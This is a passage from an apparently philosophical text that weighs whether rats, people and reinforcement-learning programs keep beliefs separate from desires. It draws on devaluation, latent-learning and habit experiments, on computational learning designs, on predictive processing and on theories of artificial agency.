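This design rules out a simpler explanation, which would be hard to do with a single lever. A rat with a rigid response to "lever, and I am hungry" would press less after any large meal, without any record of what the lever produced. But the rat is equally full whichever lever it approaches, so hunger can't explain why it prefers one of them. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses the same idea with one lever and two flavours of liquid food. Mice with only limited training pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes with the other.

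### When a new need is not enough

A third kind of experiment changes what the animal needs. Dickinson and Dawson (1988, 1989) trained rats that were hungry but not thirsty. Pressing a lever gave them dry pellets, and pulling a chain gave them sucrose solution. Both rewards satisfy hunger, but only the solution relieves thirst. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and put them back with the lever and the chain.

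The thirsty rats favoured the chain only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty, though they could have done so somewhere quite unlike the experimental chamber. Dickinson calls this *incentive learning*. The rats had to learn by drinking the solution that it was worth having when they were thirsty.

Heyes and Dickinson use this result to warn that a rat that fails to adjust may lack either the belief or the desire, and that the failure alone is not enough to tell which. In the first test, the rats knew what the chain produced but did not yet want it more than pellets. A researcher who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that they didn't know what it produced.

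The rats that did adjust had never pulled a chain to relieve thirst, so their training could not have produced an entry such as "when thirsty, pull the chain" for them to follow. When they were thirsty, they used what they had learned about the chain while hungry, much as an animal that has climbed trees only for fruit might climb one to escape a dog.

### Three readings of the same rats

Dickinson thinks the rats reasoned. They learned in training that pulling the chain gives sucrose solution, learned later that sucrose solution relieves thirst, and put the two facts together. According to Papineau, Dickinson thinks the rats hold these facts in something like sentences.

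Papineau agrees that the rats made an inference, but he thinks dispositions were enough for it, without a separate state that represents what the chain does. On his account, the solution satisfied the rats' hunger during training, so they came to want it for itself, as an animal comes to value a landmark on the way to food. They also became disposed to pull the chain when they wanted the solution. Later, drinking it while thirsty linked thirst to this want, so thirst now makes them want the solution and therefore pull the chain.

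Papineau's rat is much like the creature in the ten rooms that uses a table of responses. If coffee makes that creature ill, it stops wanting coffee and stops pressing the coffee button. If it learns that coffee keeps it awake, it starts to want coffee when it is sleepy, and presses the button then too. So it would pass both the devaluation test and the incentive-learning test, as long as the entries in its table were for particular outcomes such as coffee and not just for hunger or thirst. These experiments rule out animals that go straight from a situation and a drive to a response, but they do not show that rats have a store of facts.

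Sterelny objects that rats have only been seen to use such knowledge for pressing levers. This objection would apply even if Dickinson were right about the sentences, because a sentence that could guide only lever pressing would still be tied to one action.

Experimenters can test Papineau's explanation because it requires the outcome to have been rewarding when the rat learned how to get it. Otherwise, nothing would have strengthened the disposition. Similarly, the creature with the table had no entries for music until it began to like music. The test is whether a rat can learn what an action leads to while it has no interest in the result.

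Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known evidence in 1930. Their rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, the third group was making about as few errors as the group that had always found food. They could hardly have learned 14 turns from one meal, so they had apparently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

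This result is also evidence against Millikan's suggestion that only humans collect "dead facts". But the rats may have wanted to reach the end of the maze even without food. Those that never found food also improved a little, and the experimenters took every rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have been a relief. A rat could then have learned to turn left at a certain point when it wanted to get out, and food at the exit would have made it keener to get there. Papineau's explanation can therefore still hold, though it has to assume that the rats learned a good deal from a small reward.

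Other experiments come closer to the test we need. Thirsty rats learned several responses, each of which produced a drink with one of two flavours. The choice of flavour mattered little to them at the time. They later made a response more often if its flavour had become attractive through pairing with sugar, and less often if its flavour had become repellent through pairing with illness. This is hard to explain unless the rats had registered the flavours before they cared about them. Still, each flavour came in a drink that a thirsty rat wanted, so Papineau could reply that the rats had acquired a mild liking for both. An experiment whose outcome had no value at all to the animals during training would rule out this reply.

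That result would not satisfy Sterelny, who wants to see the animal use the same knowledge for another purpose. Suppose a rat learns that pushing a pole left produces pellets and pushing it right produces sucrose, and then becomes averse to pellets. Next, pushing the pole either way begins to switch off an unpleasant noise. If the rat had only Papineau's dispositions, its disposition to push left when it wanted pellets would not be triggered, and it would have no reason to prefer either direction. If it believed that pushing left brings pellets, it would have a reason to push right to avoid them, and would be using what it knew about food to decide how to stop a noise. The murderer in the house does something similar when she doesn't ring her friends because using the telephone might bring the police.

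### How practice produces habits

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for either 100 or 500 food pellets, then devalued the pellets by pairing them with illness. The rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards. Those that had earned 500 did not, even though they had learned to dislike the pellets just as the first group had.

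Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*, meaning that a stimulus triggers the response and the animal's knowledge of the outcome plays no part. The state behind a habit is fully coupled. But rats of the same species, pressing the same kind of lever, passed the test after less practice. A devaluation test therefore shows only what controls a particular action at a particular time, and an animal that fails it may still act for outcomes when it does things it has practised less.

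Long practice does not always produce habits. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats remained sensitive to the outcome, and apparently became more so, when food depended on how many times they pressed. Experiments that produce habits often reward the first press after a certain interval instead.

The reward schedule could matter because it affects how much evidence a rat gets that its pressing makes a difference. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times gets four, so the evidence is constant. If a pellet instead becomes available about every 30 seconds, both rats get about two a minute and have much less evidence.

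### The trouble with human habits

Although everybody has habits, it has proved surprisingly difficult to produce one in a laboratory by making people practise. Until 2018, only one experiment had found that people became less sensitive to devaluation with more practice. Elizabeth Tricomi and others published it in 2009, and it had 31 participants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five further attempts, all of which failed.

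| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
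| Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

To devalue an outcome, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, removed one earphone, announced that certain coins would now reduce people's winnings, or let people eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more, depending on the task. In the first experiment, people made 74% fewer responses to the signal for the disconnected shock but only 2% fewer to the signal for the other shock. In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably change this. The last two experiments were close copies of Tricomi's.

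Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories and again found no effect of longer training. Most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill. They suggested that a single day of training had already been enough to create habits, so two more days made little difference.

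*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. The paper tested this with an experiment that used money instead of food. Participants earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money, until a message announced that one of the two would now cost them money.

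Of 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour and 36 adjusted it less. Those 36 included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days. If habits had made them inflexible, the proportion should have risen with more training. The less flexible people also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed Pool's experiment, they found that people who had lost less of their liking for the snack also changed their behaviour less, although the correlation was weak (0.20).

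This is the mistake that Heyes and Dickinson warned about. Like the thirsty rats that did not yet value sucrose, some of these people failed to adjust because their desires had not changed in the way the experimenters intended. With rats, researchers can test this by offering the food and seeing whether the animal eats it. The correlation is weak, so other influences may also have mattered, but it is hard to see how habits that reached full strength in one day could explain the results with money.

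*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of practice reduced their key pressing as much as people with less practice did.

Practice does seem to create habits in people, but they usually have time to override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were more biased towards the familiar responses when they answered within about a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. The laboratory habits may also be weak. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

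All of this is consistent with the claim that people have decoupled beliefs. A woman who reaches for the light switch during a power cut is acting out of habit, but she also believes the power is out, and will look for a candle because of that belief.

### Which animals act for outcomes

Most devaluation experiments have used rats, mice or people. For other animals, we mostly have to rely on weaker evidence about how they learn.

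Godfrey-Smith uses a 2013 review by Perry, Barron and Cheng to compare two kinds of learning. In *classical conditioning*, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as when a dog learns that a bell predicts food. Nearly every major group of animals with a left and a right side can do this, including a worm with only 302 neurons, and there is one report of it in a sea anemone. In *instrumental learning*, an animal repeats actions that have had good results. This ability is spread less evenly across animal groups. Bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs have it, but the review found no reports of it in spiders, wasps or worms.

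Every animal in the review that could learn instrumentally could also learn classically, but some animals could learn only classically. Godfrey-Smith infers that classical conditioning probably came first and that instrumental learning evolved several times. He is cautious about the gaps, since experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli or never published their failures.

An animal can learn instrumentally without acting for an outcome. A cricket could learn which action is rewarded simply because each reward strengthens the link from the situation to the response. It would then keep responding after the reward had lost its value. Far fewer species may therefore act for outcomes than learn from rewards.

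Some birds at least register outcomes. Papineau describes an experiment by Akins and Zentall (1998), who trained Japanese quails either to peck at a treadle or to step on it while other quails watched. The observers copied the action only if they had seen the demonstrator get food. This went against Papineau's prediction that animals other than humans would be insensitive to another animal's reward. But the sight of food might merely have made the observers more inclined to copy. An experimenter could test this by making the observers dislike that food before letting them use the treadle. If they then copied less, they must have connected the action with the food it produced.

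The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a different way to compare animals. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he describes a tower of creatures that differ in how they get rid of bad behaviour:

- *Darwinian* creatures depend on natural selection, which removes individuals born with the wrong responses.
- *Skinnerian* creatures try things out and repeat what works.
- *Popperian* creatures try things out in their heads first. As Karl Popper put it, this lets our theories "die in our stead".
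- *Gregorian* creatures also use tools for thinking, especially language, that give them the benefit of what others have discovered.

On Dennett's more generous definition, a creature is Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to filter its options for new behaviour instead of choosing blindly. Fish would then qualify. Godfrey-Smith thinks this definition is too broad, because even classical conditioning filters behaviour in this sense. On his account, a Popperian creature assesses the *consequences* of an action before performing it. People can do this, and some mammals and birds may be able to.

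Adams and Dickinson's rats fall somewhere between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. A purely Skinnerian rat would start pressing the lever less only after it had pressed it and tasted the disgusting food. The real rats pressed less without that experience, so something in them had already applied the food's new value to the action. But they were reassessing an action they had often performed, and a full Popperian creature can also assess one it has never tried.

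Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this ability from understanding cause and effect well enough to turn an observation into a new action. An animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall might learn to look for fruit on windy days. An animal with a better grasp of causes would realise that it could shake the branch itself. Taylor and colleagues (2014) used a puzzle box to test New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users, on a similar problem. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but, unlike two-year-old children, did not discover the new actions that their experience should have suggested.

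## Computational designs that separate or merge facts and goals

An animal could use any of several methods to assess an action before performing it, and behavioural tests do not always distinguish them. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards, have specified these methods as exact procedures, so we can work out what each one stores, what it computes only at the moment of choice, and which changes make it fail.

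A small maze is enough to compare these designs. A rat stands at a junction where the left corridor leads to a box of cheese, worth 1 to the rat, and the right corridor leads to a box of grain, worth 0.4. The rat has run the maze many times and always turns left. Then either the rat eats some of the cheese in its home cage and falls ill, which makes cheese worthless to it, or an experimenter walls off the left corridor and places the rat inside that corridor, where it finds the wall. In both cases, the rat should turn right when it is back at the junction, because it has learned about the change, even though it hasn't turned left since.

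### Probabilities and values in separate stores

Decision theory describes a choice with two kinds of number: the probability that an action will lead to an outcome, and the *utility* of that outcome, which is how much the chooser wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. If the left-hand box held cheese on only 30% of days, turning left would be worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the rat should turn right. The illness lowers U(cheese) to 0 and leaves every probability as it was. The wall changes a probability and leaves every utility as it was.

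Expected utility takes the probabilities as given. A *model-based* learner builds them up from experience, one step at a time. It stores T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in place *s* leads to place s′, and separately R(s), the reward in each place. When it has to choose, it calculates the value Q of each action from the Bellman equation, which *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* gives in an equivalent form:

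Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the best course that can follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 because the maze is short. To value a left turn, the rat follows its stored steps from the junction to the corridor and from the corridor to the cheese, and adds up the rewards. After the illness, R(cheese) is 0, so turning left is worth 0 and the rat turns right at once. It does the same after finding the wall, because its stored steps no longer lead from the left corridor to the cheese.

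This design extends the store of outcomes from the ten-room world to actions with several steps. Its drawback is the amount of computation the agent must do when it chooses. In a maze with ten two-way forks in a row, the agent has 2^10 = 1,024 routes to compare.

### One number for each action

A *model-free* learner avoids that work by storing a single value for each action. In its simplest form, it adjusts the value after each trip:

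new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error the learner corrects each time. Suppose α is 0.5. The illness happened in the home cage, so the value of turning left is still 1, and the rat turns left. It finds cheese it doesn't want, and the value falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. That is still more than 0.4, so the rat turns left again. The value then falls to 0.25, so the rat turns right on the third trip.

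Long routes can slow this down further. The learner often adjusts the value of one place towards its current value for the next place, without waiting for the end of the route. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the error in this case as

δ = r + γV(next place) − V(this place),

where r is the immediate reward. Bad news then travels back one place per trip. If the rat judges a left turn by the value of the left corridor, and the corridor by the value of the cheese, the value of a left turn after successive trips is 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.31. It makes four bad trips instead of two.

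The single number merges a fact with a want. A value of 0.5 could mean a certain reward worth 0.5 or an even chance of a reward worth 1, and the rat stores nothing that distinguishes the two. It has no entry about cheese to correct when the cheese loses its value.

### Storing where behaviour leads

The *successor representation* is a compromise between these designs. It stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to place s′ that the animal can expect if it starts from *s* and behaves as it usually does, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits Dayan with showing that the value of a place is then

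V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′).

*Reward Bases* derives this by regrouping a sum. Let r be the list of rewards in all the places, and let T now be the table of probabilities of moving from each place to each other place, given how the animal behaves. Then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr.

The terms of the first sum are the reward here, the reward expected one step later, two steps later, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. Regrouping the terms puts everything about movement in M and all the rewards in r.

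For the rat at the junction, we can keep one row of M for each turn:

| | Visits to cheese | Visits to grain | Value at first | Value after the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.4 = 1 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

The rat turns right as soon as the cheese becomes worthless, and it doesn't have to trace any routes to do so.

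When the rat finds the wall, however, it can correct the row for the corridor it is standing in, but it updates the row for turning left only when it turns left. Back at the junction, that row still predicts one visit to the cheese, so the rat turns left. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted number of visits falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The rat makes two bad trips, the same number as a model-free rat.

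For a third kind of change, suppose the right corridor has an empty side room that the rat has always walked past on its way to the grain. The experimenter puts honey worth 2 in the side room and places the rat in the right corridor, and the rat finds the honey. The maze's layout is unchanged, but the row for turning right contains no visits to the side room, so the rat values a right turn at 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 2 = 0.4 and keeps turning left. A model-based rat would see that it could turn right and then go into the side room.

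The successor representation fails here because it records where the rat's behaviour has led, and that behaviour depended on what the rat used to want. It separates facts from present rewards, but not from the goals that formed the rat's habits.

| Design | What it stores | What it works out when choosing | Cheese becomes worthless | Wall blocks the corridor | Honey in the side room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
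| Model-based | Each step, and the reward in each place | The total reward along each route | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |
| Successor representation | Expected visits after each turn, and the reward in each place | Visits multiplied by rewards | Adapts at once | Two bad trips | Misses it until it tries the right again |
| Model-free | One value for each turn | Which value is larger | Two bad trips | Two bad trips | Misses it until it tries the right again |

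Even so, the entry that links turning left with cheese is not tied to one use. The rat can use it to get cheese while it likes cheese and to avoid cheese once it no longer does, as premise 3 of the argument from practical reasoning requires. But the rat cannot combine that entry with new information about the corridor.

### How people cope with the two kinds of change

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on both kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw the sequences again without the opening pictures. In some games, the two rewards had changed places. In others, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Either change made the worse opening picture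 the better one. The players then rated which opening picture they preferred.

People shifted their preferences after both changes, but more so when the rewards had changed places. They also took longer to answer after the sequence changed. In control games, where nothing changed, their preferences stayed the same, so forgetting does not explain the shifts.

In the second experiment, 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. This experiment added a change like the honey in the side room, in which a large new reward made a previously inferior choice the best one. After a change in the rewards at the end, the odds that people changed their first choice were about 2.2 times the odds after a change in where the choices led, and about 1.9 times the odds after the new reward that called for a different choice along the way.

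Momennejad and colleagues fit these results well by combining the successor representation with model-based calculation. No single design fits them. A model-free learner would not have adapted to any of the changes, a model-based learner would have adapted equally to all of them, and a learner with only a successor representation would have adapted to one.

People may instead be model-based but learn about rewards faster than about routes. A 2026 follow-up, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. After three encounters with a change, this learner would have corrected 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of an error about a reward but only 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of an error about a route. This could explain the first experiment without a successor representation. It fits the castle results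 less well, because people adapted less to the new reward than to the other change, even though both changes involved rewards.

People might also repair a successor representation while they rest by replaying remembered steps. A rat that replayed "junction, left corridor, wall" could correct its row for turning left without making another trip. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested the idea with 24 people, who played thieves choosing which buildings to rob, and concluded that replay helps people plan.

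These findings weaken an inference from the experiments on rats. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the successor representation and model-based learning make the same predictions about outcome devaluation and latent learning. A rat that stops working for food it has come to dislike may therefore have a record only of where its habits lead, not of the separate steps. People evidently have some knowledge of the steps, since they adapted to changed routes better than a successor representation alone would allow.

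### Replacing desires with predictions

All the designs so far contain rewards or utilities. According to some versions of the *predictive processing* theory, the brain needs neither, because predictions can serve as both beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains and criticises the theory. On this theory, higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas, which send back the error. The brain can reduce the error by changing the prediction to fit the world, as it does in perception, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, which the theory calls *active inference*. When a woman reaches for a mug, her brain predicts the sensations of already holding it, and the error sets off reflexes that move her arm until the prediction comes true.

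On this account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. The philosopher Andy Clark defends this idea in *Beyond desire* (2020), writing that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire".

Critics have asked why a creature that only reduces prediction error doesn't settle in a dark room, where it could predict everything. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report the usual answer in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, which is that the creature has stubborn, optimistic predictions, such as that its stomach will be full. As it gets hungry in the dark, the error grows, and it can remove the error only by going out to eat.

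A prediction that persists despite contrary evidence resembles an intention on Millikan's account, in which one state both represents what a person will do and gets her to do it. But an intention is about the future, so a woman who intends to be at the barber's at ten can also know that she is still at home. The prediction that moves an arm is about the present, so it conflicts with an accurate belief about where the arm is now.

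### Wanting one thing while expecting another

Whether the brain revises a prediction or acts on it depends on *precision*, the weight it gives to the prediction compared with the evidence. In the simplest case, the resulting estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (prediction weight × predicted value + evidence weight × sensed value) ÷ (sum of the weights).

Suppose a woman's hand is at her side, 30 centimetres from a mug, and her brain predicts that the hand is at the mug. If the prediction has a weight of 9 and the evidence a weight of 1, her brain estimates that the hand is 27 centimetres closer to the mug than it really is. The prediction is strong enough to move the arm, but the estimate is badly wrong. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is off by only 3 centimetres, but the prediction is too weak to move the arm much.

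Yon and colleagues object that a single state therefore cannot represent both that the hand is at her side and that she wants it on the mug. Proponents suggest that the brain turns down its perception of a movement until the movement is complete. But people monitor and correct their movements along the way, for example when something knocks the arm off course. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for the theory as applied to speech.

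The objection is narrow enough to be consistent with the thesis. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as others do. Spinal reflexes could use states that combine the two, while the woman's choice of a drink relies on separate beliefs and desires.

In other cases, wants go against expectations. Yon and colleagues cite people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A theory with only one kind of state has to use it to explain both the expectation and the urge.

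Junker and colleagues add a problem about learning, which they take from Colin Klein. Suppose a man drinks because he predicts "When I am thirsty, I drink water." The prediction has to resist evidence, or an afternoon of thirst without water would count against it and he would stop looking for water. But if he learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. He could instead predict "When I am thirsty, I drink water unless it is contaminated", but he would need another exception for every other reason not to drink. If his desires are separate from his beliefs, he can stop wanting this water and leave his other beliefs unchanged.

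### Preferences in a matrix of their own

Junker and colleagues argue that these objections apply to only one version of predictive processing. In a version that Karl Friston and others introduced in 2015, a creature compares plans by their *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk.

Risk measures how far a plan's outcomes would be from those a creature prefers. Ambiguity measures how much uncertainty the plan would leave. The creature favours plans with a low total of the two, so it will explore even if it wants nothing in particular.

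In the maze, the rat's preferences are expressed as probabilities, say 0.6 for cheese, 0.3 for grain and 0.1 for an empty corridor. If a turn is certain to lead to one outcome, its risk is log2(1/p), where p is the preference probability of that outcome. The rat can see what it finds, so there is no ambiguity. After the illness, the preferences become, say, 0.1 for cheese and 0.8 for grain, with the empty corridor still at 0.1.

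| | Risk of turning left | Risk of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Cheese becomes worthless | 3.32 | 0.32 |
| Wall blocks the corridor | 3.32 | 1.74 |

The rat turns left at first and switches at once after either change, for the same reason a model-based rat does. In the standard mathematics, matrix A records what the rat can expect to observe in each place, B records how one place leads to another under each plan, and C contains the preferred outcomes. The illness changes only C, and the wall changes only B.

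Friston and his colleagues nevertheless describe preferences as prior beliefs about what the creature will observe. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution, and that a distribution can have either direction of fit, depending on how the creature uses it. They imagine a creature that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red, so it can want one thing while expecting another. They report that Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer similarly argued in 2022 that some terms in this mathematics play the role of desires.

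A separate matrix is not enough if the same evidence changes all the matrices in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal by Sajid and others in which a creature comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. They compare the creature to a visitor in Italy who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he loves spaghetti. In the simulations by Sajid and others, creatures that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. A rat that learned its preferences this way would come to want dead ends if it met them often enough.

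The reply therefore preserves predictive processing by dropping the claim that conflicts with the thesis. Yon and colleagues anticipated this reply. They would welcome a version with distinct beliefs and desires, but they point out that it would only partly achieve the aim of explaining everything as error reduction.

Friston's *free energy principle* holds that anything that keeps itself in existence will behave as if it were predicting its surroundings. Some of his followers infer, more radically, that goals and desires do not really exist. But the principle applies to a birch tree as well as to a person, so it can't settle whether the person keeps her facts and goals apart.

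### Categories that depend on goals

A model-based learner needs a list of situations before it can record what leads to what, and the usual theory treats this list as independent of what the learner wants. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) challenges this assumption, proposing that goals determine which situations an agent tells apart. Somebody crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while somebody hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are free taxis. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve our purpose when we want to drink.

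The main example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. If you care only about getting there, all six are equally good, and you can treat them as one group. If you also want coffee and only some routes pass your favourite café, you need two groups. Each group is a *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal.

The formal definition begins with an *experience*, which is a sequence of observations and actions. Any way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, and so produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal *g* is a ranking of these distributions. Two distributions A and B are equivalent when each is at least as good as the other:

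A ~ B if and only if A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Telic states are groups of equivalent distributions of experiences. An agent learns by adjusting its behaviour so that the experiences it produces become statistically closer to those in a telic state it prefers.

Sorting experience this way could save a lot of memory. Amir and colleagues consider a rat that gets food only after visiting several places in order, with limits on the time between visits. A standard learner may need a separate state for every combination of visited and unvisited places. With ten places, that is 2^10 = 1,024 states, before adding any to track time. If the rat sorts experiences by whether they meet the goal, it can ignore every other difference.

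Amir and colleagues also allow for agents that can't detect small differences and so treat two ways of behaving as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than some margin. Taken literally, this rule doesn't sort ways of behaving into separate groups. With a margin of 0.1, success rates of 0.50 and 0.58 are equivalent, and so are 0.58 and 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 are not. Amir and colleagues avoid this problem in a worked example about a corridor by using fixed thresholds.

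If what an agent tells apart depends on its goal, it may seem that it can't have a belief that stays the same when the goal changes. But the proposal relies on such a belief. When you start to want coffee, you split the six routes into two groups, and you can do this only if you already know which routes pass the café. The mathematics has a place for this knowledge. The probability of an experience is the product, over all its steps, of

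e(observation | what came before) × π(action | what came before),

where π describes the agent's behaviour and e is its model of the environment. The goal appears in neither term. It only sorts the experiences that e and π make likely. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has this model and leave aside how it acquires one. Their agent therefore keeps facts apart from preferences after all, and forms its goal-dependent categories on top of them.

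The challenge would be more serious if goals also shaped the model. Someone who never drank coffee might then walk past the café for years without noticing it. When she first wanted coffee, she would have no "dead fact" about the café's location to consult. Amir and colleagues cite evidence that goals affect even the brain's maps of space. For example, *grid cells*, which help animals keep track of their position, adapt to current goals.

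This would limit how general her beliefs are, but it would not tie them to actions, because a category formed for one goal can still serve others. If the woman with a body in the next room is the murderer, she may start sorting the neighbourhood's carpets by whether they could hide a corpse. She can then use her belief that the man upstairs has such a carpet to borrow it, to throw suspicion on him, or to work out why the police are searching his flat. Similarly, if the rat in the maze distinguishes cheese from grain only because it likes cheese better, it can still use the distinction to avoid cheese after it has been ill.

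Telic states would be incompatible with decoupled beliefs only if an agent stored only telic states and lost its categories whenever its goal changed. A rat that cared only about being fed would then store both corridors of a maze as "leads to food". If the cheese in one corridor later made it ill, the rat could not work out which corridor to avoid and would have to explore the maze again.

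## Whether artificial agents have separate beliefs and desires

The model-based rat in the numerical example kept its record of the maze's corridors separate from its liking for cheese. Engineers build working programs that keep the same separation, and philosophers have asked whether those programs act for reasons. They have also asked whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have beliefs and desires, although nobody designed them to store facts and goals separately.

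### Programs that learn from consequences

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the least that a system must do to count as an agent. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if it results from an inner state that indicates something about the surroundings, and if the creature learned to respond to that state partly because of what it indicates. For example, when a bird learns to eat red pellets, its pecking counts as action because it learned to peck when in a visual state that goes with red pellets.

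AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets the theory's conditions, and Butlin thinks this shows that they are too weak. AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which it assigned a probability to each category for a given picture, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network. Some pattern inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas and to produce the answer "panda". But AlexNet pursues no goal, and like a heart, it performs a function without being an agent.

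A program that learns Atari video games by reinforcement learning makes moves that affect what it sees next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The program receives only the change in its score, never the correct move. It can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. He defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process. This process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase some kind of reward over a series of moves.

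Two programs that behave identically can therefore differ in whether they are agents. Suppose an engineer records every move of the Atari program and uses supervised learning to train a second program to copy them. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning took no account of where moves lead. Like Millikan, he holds that a system's status depends on its history. He also excludes language models that have learned only to predict the next word of existing text, because their predictions during training do not change the text that follows. This exclusion does not cover models that engineers later train by reinforcement learning.

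A program that stores one value for each action can have minimal agency, so minimal agency does not require separate facts and goals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that programs that search ahead using a model of their surroundings can do more, and that we may reasonably call this acting for reasons. One such program, R-Max, keeps a table of where each action leads and a separate table of rewards, as the model-based rat does. R-Max compares every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins the best one.

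Oddly, even the creature with the store would apparently not be an agent by Butlin's criterion, because one press ends each episode in the ten-room world and so no press affects what the creature meets next. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about programs that only learn which of several options gives the most reward. But the creature with the store does relate means to ends, so his criterion does not separate systems that can reason practically from those that can't.

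### Agency in several dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single line separates agents from non-agents. He rates systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without help. A person who can move only her eyes has little efficacy but may score highly on everything else. A program that plays video games unprompted has some autonomy but can affect only a virtual world.

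Separating facts from goals matters to two of the dimensions. A high degree of goal-directedness requires separate representations of how valuable outcomes are and which actions produce them. R-Max has both, and Dung thinks Butlin's "acting for reasons" means only having them.

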